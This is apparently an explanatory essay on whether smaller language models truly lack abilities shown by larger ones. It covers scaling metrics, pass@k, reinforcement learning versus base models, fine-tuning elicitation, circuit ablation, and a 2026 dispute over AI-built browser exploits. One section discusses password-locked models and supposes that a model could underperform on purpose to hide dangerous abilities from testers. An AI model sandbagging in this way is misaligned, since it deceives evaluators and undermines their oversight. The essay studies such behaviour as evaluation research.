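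A smooth curve can still be steep. The fitted curve for three-digit subtraction goes from 10 to 90 per cent success with only a sixfold increase in equivalent compute, whereas the same rise for unscrambling words takes about a 160-fold increase. If a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model are trained on equal amounts of text, their compute differs tenfold, which is enough for the smaller one to fail nearly every subtraction and the larger one to get nearly all of them right.

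### What one number leaves out

A single index can show that one model is generally stronger than another, and testers can use it to predict a model's score on a new task. If the model does much worse than predicted, the tester has a reason to look for a specific weakness or a fault in the test. But the index cannot identify a missing ability, because a model can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Two models could have the same index even if one is better at coding and the other at languages. An ability that few benchmark questions require will also hardly affect the index.

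The formula also assumes that models differ by degree. It gives a success rate above zero for any finite ability and difficulty, so it cannot show that a capability is absent. A good overall fit shows that this assumption works for most models and tasks, but there could still be a few exceptions.

Kearns examined whether the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of BIG-Bench tasks chosen for their difficulty, reflected more than one capability. A conventional analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor correlated with model size, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size rather than a general ability. He then built a statistical model that included size explicitly and assumed an S-shaped relation between capability and score. It produced three main factors, accounting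 for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

Kearns reports that the smallest of these three capabilities is found mostly in the largest models. It matters most for tasks with several steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. On the continuous scale he used, this capability starts to rise at a larger model size than the other two and then rises more steeply. This could mean that small models lack the ability, but an ability that improves late and quickly would show the same pattern. The analysis was exploratory and used only multiple-choice questions, so the factors may not match real abilities.

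The number of capabilities found also depends on the measurement scale. When Kearns used the S-shaped relation but left out model size, he still found three factors, accounting for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up more because of the change of scale than because model size was included.

His predictions show where a common scale can fail. He fitted his method and that of Ruan and colleagues to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on each task, then predicted the rest. The average squared error (on a transformed scale) was 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worst on a task about working out when someone could have been somewhere, with errors of 5.9 for his and 10.1 for theirs. This task is among those that depend most on the late-rising capability, although errors on the task about swapped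 objects were close to average. For some abilities, the weaker models' scores may be little help in predicting how the stronger ones will do.

### Whether the gap closes over time

In a model by Fogelson and colleagues, whether developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders depends on the metric. Everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms, but the leaders also increase their spending exponentially. If the metric has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent on a benchmark, both groups approach that limit and the gap eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap can persist or grow. For unbounded metrics that grow regularly enough, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, the double logarithm of compute.

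Two measures of the same models can fall on opposite sides of the line. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model makes an error on each with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

steps. This is the exact-match formula with the success rate held fixed and the length allowed to vary. Suppose the large model always makes a tenth as many errors as the small one:

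| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, earlier | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task, earlier | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Success per step, later | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| Longest task, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The gap in success rate per step shrinks to a tenth of its earlier size, while the gap in the length of task the models can complete grows tenfold. In the earlier period, the large model would complete a 693-step task half the time, and the small model about once in a thousand attempts. A slight difference in reliability per step can therefore leave the small model practically unable to complete long tasks.

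Whether a bounded or an unbounded metric is better depends on the purpose. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. A stronger engine would win almost no additional games against humans, but it would win more against other engines. A bounded metric may suit someone who needs a routine job done, while someone who wants to delegate increasingly long projects needs an unbounded one.

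The result concerns the long run, and the gap on a bounded metric may widen for a long time before it closes. The result also assumes that small developers keep training better models. A small model that has finished training does not improve, so the result gives no reason to expect it to gain the capabilities it lacks.

### When near misses don't count

For many uses, only the exact result matters. A program that is 95 per cent correct may not run at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues against relying on smoother metrics because people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and it is unclear whether smoother metrics can predict it. For tasks such as writing code, there may be no obvious smoother metric. The paper also suggests that researchers may be choosing the smooth metric in hindsight, after seeing a jump on the all-or-nothing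 one.

This is a strong objection to using smooth metrics as reassurance about what the next model will do. It is weaker as an account of what the small model lacks, because exact match hides the difference between a model that gets nine tokens out of ten right and one that writes nonsense.

Partial credit can hide a missing step, though. A model that adds each column correctly but never carries would answer 6,217 to 4,731 + 2,586, when the correct answer is 7,317. It gets two of the four digits right, but it will fail every sum that requires carrying. If a larger model learns to carry, edit distance may show only a modest improvement even though the model has learned a new procedure. A smooth curve on arithmetic is therefore weaker evidence for a difference of degree than it appears. The tester would also need to check whether the errors are scattered or all come from the same missing step.

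Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps but not the one that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues plotted them against model size, so the two results differ in what they compare as well as in the tasks they use.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, since researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal activity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Much of this evidence comes from following a single model through training. It shows that learning can be sudden, but a small model might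 go through the same transition later than a large one.

### Successes and failures at the same size

Most studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. With some seeds, performance rose smoothly as models grew, and with others it jumped.

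The share of successful runs and the average score both rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. If 30 per cent of small models and 70 per cent of large ones learn a task, a researcher who trains one of each has a 49 per cent chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing the opposite. The researcher would probably report the first result as an emergent ability. In a related counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

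Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match marking had created the two groups. They replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, a measure without a cutoff, and the groups remained. This counts against the claim that an individual model's ability is always a matter of degree. The probability that a model would learn the task did change gradually with model size.

Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Models with one layer added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Among deeper models, the runs abruptly split into two groups at three layers, a smaller size than most runs needed to succeed. A task can therefore become learnable at a size well below the one at which a typical run first succeeds.

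Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the 500-million-parameter models split into a group scoring near 0 and a group scoring at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around that level or above. The smaller models also split in their loss on the MMLU questions, but their loss on the training data formed a single group, so, as in the OLMo experiment, models with similar average loss differed on a particular task.

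These runs all started from the same trained model, so they probably varied less than independent runs would. The split also had little to do with knowledge of the exam subjects. The models near 0 had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and you could not tell from an exam score alone whether they knew any of the answers.

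## The case that the smaller model has the ability but does not show it

Hu and Frank found that demanding test formats hurt small models more than large ones in most of the model families they tested, though the effect was clearer for some abilities than for others. When this happens, benchmark scores exaggerate what the small models lack.

### Easier and harder formats

In two of the four comparisons, a model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives on a list. One of these used patterns of digits in a grid, and the other used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer. The other two comparisons tested predicting the last word of a passage and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. They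 compared the model's answers to a question in words with the probabilities it gave to the words themselves.

Larger models showed a statistically significant drop in the easier format's advantage for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions. In the Pythia family, the advantage stayed about the same at every size in three of the four comparisons, which Hu and Frank suspect was because Pythia had much less training data. Across checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, directly measured word prediction reached a high level early in training and then levelled off, while results on the worded question kept improving, so a tester who used only the worded question would have underestimated the early checkpoints.

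Guessing could account for some of this. A model without the ability will almost never write the right answer, but it will often pick it from a short list by chance, so there can be a large gap between the two formats even when the model has no hidden ability. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred odd answers that were neither. The word-prediction result is better evidence because both formats measured the probability of the right word, and there was no list to guess from.

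*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found a similar problem with a memory test from psychology, in which the model sees a sequence of items and must recall the one a set number of places back. Models in the weakest group scored 20 per cent or less when the distance was two or three places. The researchers then compared the probabilities models gave to the answers that would be right for different distances. They traced the failures of one model in the weakest group to misunderstanding the task rather than to limited memory.

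Some formats also limit how much computation a model can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that models may fail when they must answer immediately but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps.

### Trying many times

A tester can also look for a hidden ability by letting the model attempt each question repeatedly. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the attempts differ. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, then

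pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the small model that scored 0 out of 100 had a 1 per cent chance on every question, it would solve about 63 of them with 100 attempts at each. If instead it could always solve one question in a hundred of that kind and never the others, more attempts would not help.

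In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to work from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Simply using c/n in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard formula, which Chen and colleagues introduced for code generation in 2021, instead gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the tester makes 200 attempts and 2 succeed. A random selection of 100 attempts will miss both successes about one time in four (100/200 × 99/199 ≈ 0.25), so the estimate of pass@100 is 75 per cent. If the model's true success rate is 1 per cent, its true pass@100 is 63 per cent, so this estimate is too high. Other sets of 200 attempts would give estimates that are too low. The model would have no successes 13 per cent of the time, for an estimate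 of 0, and exactly one success 27 per cent of the time, for an estimate of 50 per cent. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimate is the correct 63 per cent.

Guesses can inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 256 times on each problem would find the answer to 23 per cent of them, and a model that could rule out most of the numbers would do better. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess.

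Pass@k also counts a success when one of the attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which one. An attacker can tell immediately whether a break-in has worked, so a tool that works one time in a hundred is useful to anyone who can make enough attempts. But a patient who receives a hundred diagnoses, one of them right, is no better off without a way to identify the right one. A high pass@k therefore means that the model can produce right answers, but this is useful in practice only where someone can check them easily and reliably.

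### Before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers have used pass@k mainly to argue about two checkpoints of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and one from after it. In this training, a developer has a base model attempt problems that a program can grade, then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This can substantially raise scores in mathematics and programming. Both checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the higher scores, but it is still unclear whether the earlier checkpoint lacked the ability or rarely showed it.

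Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned substantial probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

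The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The AIME sample is too small to rule out that guessing helped the base models there, so the programming results are more convincing.

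The training method offers one explanation. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and there is nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 1 per cent and groups of 16, every attempt fails 85 per cent of the time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer.

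Later experiments have reproduced much of this pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Attempts per problem | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

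The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, but some of the base model's gains from extra attempts may come from guessing. The marking program checked only the final answer, and in a separate set of 16 attempts per problem, the base model gave more distinct answers on average (9.4 against 8.0).

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much help the base model needed. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. They then let the base model write the solution but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This raised success to 18.4 per cent, 90 per cent of the gain. The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution but could not make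 the remaining choices by itself. When the researchers used its own preferred tokens at those points, after the same opening word, success was only 14.7 per cent.

Two other experiments found that base models could already do most of what reinforcement learning seemed to teach them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the grade-school problems it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. This was an easy test, because the base model had failed these problems only when made to pick the most probable token at every step, and about 24 per cent of its ordinary attempts already succeeded. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models clearly led with up to 64 attempts, but that the lead narrowed as the number of attempts rose towards 256.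 It concludes that the training mainly makes known facts easier to recall.

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or tasks in which a model acts over several rounds, might produce different results. Both ideas now have some support. In the Qwen experiment, short training mostly improved the format of the answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even under lenient marking. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on tasks with several rounds, such as multi-turn programming, trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several models.

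*AuXSpec* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the same model after reinforcement learning (RL), on the task of writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the starting model solved 85.7 per cent and the RL-trained model solved 96.3 per cent. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. The starting model did worse with 256 attempts than the RL-trained model did with 8. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL-trained model had few problems left to solve.

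Even this doesn't establish that the starting model could never solve the 33 problems. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so an "absent" answer is just one too rare to turn up within the budget. In long tasks, small weaknesses can also multiply to make success rare. Suppose a task takes 20 correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, which is useless to anyone who needs the task done. If training raises the rate per decision to 90 per cent, the model will succeed 12 per cent of the time. A test with 256 attempts would suggest a new ability, although the training had only made existing behaviour more reliable.

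Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to produce a particular string of text. Before training, the model produced it in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. All-or-nothing rewards failed, but partial credit for getting closer raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. The paper presents this as learning a new behaviour. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the base model already had it, because a rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt gives a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

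The evidence favours Yue and colleagues on mathematics problems with a single answer. On longer tasks it favours their critics, if a model that fails a few hundred attempts can reasonably be said to lack the ability.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Unlike prompting or repeated attempts, fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can bring out abilities that no known prompt does. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast what larger models would do. On some tasks, small models given only a few examples in the prompt score no better than guessing. The researchers found that fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a smaller scale than models that were only prompted. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data, fitted a curve to how far this point moved, and used the curve to predict the scale at which models without fine-tuning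 would begin to succeed. They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed.

The size at which an ability "emerges" therefore depends partly on how hard the tester works to elicit it. This assumes the fine-tuning brought out part of the ability rather than teaching it from scratch.

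One way to tell unlocking from teaching is to consider how much information the examples contain. Suppose a task depends on a secret ordering of 100 tokens, like the planted task that small models failed to learn when it was rare. Each example shows which of two tokens comes first, so it gives the model at most one bit. There are 100! possible orderings, so identifying the right one takes at least log₂(100!) ≈ 525 examples. If a model answers nearly all unseen pairs correctly after five examples, it must have known most of the ordering already. Success after 5,000 examples would not show whether the model knew any of it beforehand.

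Most skills have no such exact count, but the reasoning still applies. A handful of examples can show a model which format to use, but they can't teach it a general ability to program. The case that the examples unlock an existing ability is stronger if the model improves abruptly after only a few, and if examples on one topic also improve its answers on others. As a control, the tester can also give the same examples to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability, such as a very early checkpoint, and see whether it improves as much.

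The content of the examples also matters. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, training on solutions written by a stronger model, can extend the range of problems a model solves, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested. Long worked solutions can contain methods that the smaller model did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a combination of the two approaches. The researchers found problems just beyond the base model's ability, gave it some guidance from a teacher on a few of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's help was limited, but because of it, the gain can't be attributed entirely to abilities the model already had.

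### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can properly test elicitation methods only if they know what a model is able to do. Greenblatt and colleagues created such a case by training "password-locked" models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully. Training on one kind of task often unlocked others, even when those had different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark the answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable. Because fine-tuning usually recovers an ability hidden this way, a failure after careful fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. That evidence is weaker where good examples don't exist, for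 instance because the hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

A lock added with a little fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than a habit acquired over a model's whole training. A larger model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, perhaps because it has learned to recognise tests and avoid high scores on dangerous tasks. The measured gap would then be too small, or would even favour the smaller model. Reinforcement learning might not correct this, because a model that never makes a real attempt produces no successes to reinforce.

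### Claude Mythos Preview and the small open models

A dispute in 2026 was about what a smaller model can do with the right help. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, partly because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but in several hundred attempts it produced only two working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control another 29 times. The two models are successive releases, so the comparison does not show that size caused the difference.

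Anthropic describes the test in the model's system card, the report it publishes alongside a new model. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus had found and makes five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. To succeed, it has to read a secret and copy it elsewhere, which code on a web page normally cannot do. The test leaves out defences including the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. If the 181 successes came from these 250 attempts, the success rate was 72 per cent.

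Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were not separate tests of skill. Anthropic therefore ran a version without those flaws. Mythos Preview still did best, and overall it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, did better once the two flaws were removed. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised them as promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected the others. If so, Sonnet's original score understated its ability, and testers discovered this only by removing the two flaws.

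Opus 4.6 had some of the ability too. Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on the original attempts, or roughly $2,000 per working exploit. Since an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, a low success rate mostly raises the cost of getting one. Another Anthropic test, which gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, showed less sign of a hidden ability. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten targets and Opus of none, a difference far too large to be luck. Opus might still have succeeded somewhere if it had tried again.

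The security company AISLE objected that much of this did not require such an advanced model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort reports giving small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Only one worked out the full explanation of a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it operates such a system, and it later published a post comparing that system's record favourably with Mythos Preview's.

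AISLE's FreeBSD test and Anthropic's Firefox test set quite different tasks:

| | Anthropic's Firefox test | AISLE's FreeBSD test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Crashes and a running copy of the program | The flawed function and notes on its context |
| Task | Build a working exploit | Assess the code for flaws |
| Working method | Many steps, with tools | One reply, without tools |
| Check | Whether the exploit copies the secret | AISLE's grading of the written analysis |

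Finding a flaw in a large program is also harder than recognising it in a single function. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. In the comments, Fort replied that these were "toy experiments" and that AISLE's real evidence was the flaws its full system had found.

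After a reader pointed out that the smallest model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE tested six of the models three times on both versions. They found the flaw in the original code in all 18 runs, but recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18. At that rate of false alarms, a model searching 10,000 sound functions would wrongly report almost 6,700. Three of the six models were wrong about the repaired code every time. They failed the check that Harding and Sharadin recommend, because their answers did not change when the code did. The models' analyses had some substance, since all eight also calculated how much room the attacker's data would have before it overflowed. But their perfect score on the flawed code is weak evidence that they can tell flawed code from sound code.

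Fort also described FreeBSD's defences to the models and asked how an attacker might get past them. The models suggested plausible standard techniques, but none of them came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to deliver its attack. AISLE did not run any of their proposals. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw by themselves, but he expects that tools would narrow the gap. The obvious way to find out is to give the small models the Firefox test, with tools and a generous budget. Anthropic was still using that test in September 2026, when it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5.

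### What counts as equal effort

A fair comparison uses the same elicitation effort for both models, but effort can be measured in different units, and the choice of unit can change the result.

Zhang and colleagues allowed the same number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning, and the two models tied at 256 attempts. But the trained model's attempts were about twice as long, averaging 6,504 tokens against the base model's 3,248. Comparing the models at a roughly equal number of tokens would match the base model's 256 attempts with 128 by the trained model, and the base model would lead by 61.6 to 57.1 per cent.

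Comparing models at equal cost favours cheap models even more. Suppose the large model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and the small one in 0.1 per cent, but the small one costs a tenth as much to run. For the price of 100 attempts by the large model, a tester can buy 1,000 by the small one, and each model then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The large gap that appears when both models get the same number of attempts disappears when both get the same budget.

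*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of hacking ability that separate the models at different points. One of them, ExploitBench, gives every model the same software for using tools and up to 300 turns. In one version, extra prompts encourage a model to continue if it stops early. Across both versions, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so with any flaw using the shared software. Another model gained full control with two flaws when it used proprietary software, so the shared software may have limited its performance.

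ExploitGym instead gives each model two hours and the software that its developer recommends. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. These rules favour models that run quickly and developers who have put more work into their software. But Mythos Preview led by a wide margin under both sets of rules, so the choice of budget probably did not cause its lead over Opus.

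Expert time is the hardest input to equalise. An hour spent improving prompts may help one model much more than another, and testers usually know some models better than others. Small changes in wording can matter. Zhang and colleagues found that "Alright" raised the base model's success rate to 13.2 per cent, while "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6 per cent.

The best unit for measuring each model's budget depends on the decision. Cost is probably the right one for judging what a criminal group could do with each model, since the group can choose its own prompts and buy as many attempts as it can afford. Someone studying what training added would do better to hold the number of attempts or tokens constant. With either unit, testing at only one budget can mislead. Yue and colleagues found that the leading model changed as the number of attempts increased, and outside testers found that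 Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached their token limit. Testing at several budgets would show whether the smaller model is catching up and roughly how large a budget it would need to close the gap.

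## The case for comparing the models' internals

Better prompts and more attempts can reveal an ability only if somebody has thought to test for it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-diff* that a benchmark covers only the kinds of input its designers foresaw. Researchers who compare the models' internals hope to find differences nobody was looking for, and to learn what a larger model computes that a smaller one does not.

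The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose still relies on outputs. They sample many texts to which model A gives a low loss, feed the same texts to model B, and record the difference for each text x:

D(x) = loss of A on x − loss of B on x

They then repeat this with texts to which B gives a low loss. For example, they imagine one model fine-tuned on code and another on mathematics. The code model would give "i=i+1" a low loss because it is ordinary code, while the mathematics model would give it a high loss because it is a false equation, so D would be strongly negative. A researcher can read the texts with the most extreme values of D to find kinds of input on which the models differ, without having to choose a test. But a higher loss on a text does not show that a model lacks a capability, and D does not show why the models differ.

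### Removing parts of a network

Ablation is the usual way to find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. The researcher first chooses a behaviour with a clear right answer. A common choice is indirect object identification, such as completing "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent an email to" with "Anna". Researchers measure it by subtracting the logit of "Tom" from the logit of "Anna". This difference can reveal partial damage even when the model's top choice stays the same.

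The next step is to run the model with the output of one part, such as an attention head, replaced by something else. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers may never have received a zero from that head during training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to what the head does. Using the head's average output over many inputs mostly avoids this problem and still removes whatever was specific to the sentence. A more selective replacement is the head's output on an altered sentence, here one in which Anna sends the email. This removes the information about who sent it but keeps everything the two sentences have in common.

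The researcher then measures how much the result changes. Venkatesh (2026) did this for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Architecture, Not Scale*. Before the ablation, the right name's logit was on average 0.791 higher than the wrong name's, which gave the right name about 69 per cent of the two names' combined probability. After Venkatesh zeroed the most important head, the difference fell by 90 per cent to 0.082, which gave the right name about 52 per cent. Removing a random head from the middle layers did not reduce the difference.

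A drop like this shows that the task depends on the head, but other tasks may depend on it too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that mattered for all six tasks in the study, including addition and logic. One of them acts as an attention sink, meaning it directs most of its attention to a token that carries little information. The head that Venkatesh removed may also have a general role, because it is in the first layer and the same model also depended on a first-layer head to recall facts. A good ablation experiment therefore includes a second task that the ablation should not impair.

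### Direct and total effects

A head can affect the answer in two ways. Its output contributes to the logits through the residual stream, and later layers also read that output and respond to it. The head's direct effect is what its own output contributes to the logits when everything after it stays fixed. Its total effect is the whole change when a researcher removes the head and lets later layers respond:

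total effect = direct effect + effect through later parts

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly, and a later head that depends on it adds another 0.6. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by 1.6. If a later component instead makes up for 0.6 of the loss, the total effect is only 0.4, although the direct effect is still 1.0. A head can even be essential with no direct effect, for instance if it only affects where later heads attend.

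*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) limits how much later parts of a model respond when an attention head is removed. It freezes the attention patterns, so the remaining heads attend to the same positions as before. In small models made only of attention layers, the heads' contributions then add up almost exactly. Without freezing, they may not, because a later layer might use two heads but work reasonably well with either. Removing one would then reduce performance only a little, while removing both would reduce it a lot.

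Path patching measures the effect of a single route through the network. The researcher changes one head but lets the change reach the output only through chosen later heads. For example, this can show whether a head that detects the repeated name "Tom" matters because it influences the heads that copy "Anna".

### Looking for counterparts at other sizes

Researchers would first find the parts of the larger model that a capability depends on, then look for parts with the same function in the smaller one. They would also check whether removing those parts lowers the larger model's score to the smaller one's. Suppose the large model scores 40 out of 100 and the small one 0, and removing 20 particular attention heads takes the large model to 0 as well. The drop alone is weak evidence that those heads explain the difference, because enough damage will bring any model to 0. The evidence is stronger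 if removing 20 random heads leaves the score near 40, if the damaged model still performs well on other tasks, and if it makes the same mistakes as the small one.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for counterparts in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They mapped each model's circuit for a task, the smallest set of parts and connections that can do it. Testing every connection would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how important each one was. They then searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside it received the altered sentence.

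"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" tested models on four simple tasks, including making verbs agree with their subjects and indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. The same kinds of attention head tended to appear after similar amounts of training at every size. In the name task, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. Path patching showed that these steps generally accounted for more than half of their possible effect in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, but the 160-million-parameter model did it in much the same way as the 2.8-billion-parameter one, although the details varied.

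Individual heads changed more than the method they carried out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but performance hardly changed because other heads took over. A researcher who looked for that head in the later checkpoint would wrongly conclude that the ability was missing. Researchers therefore have to match parts across models by what they do. The number of parts is also a poor guide to ability, because larger models used more parts for the same tasks, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, without gaining a new ability.

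Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, so almost all their models ended up performing about equally well. Their results show that the internals behind an ability can look similar in models of different sizes, but not what the internals look like when a model lacks the ability. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks allow more ways of reaching the answer and might produce different results.

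### A change of mechanism with size

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and found a difference between the small and large models. Earlier researchers had proposed two kinds of attention head to explain this ability. Induction heads find the last place where the current token appeared and copy what came next, so after "A B … A" they make B a more likely prediction. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite".

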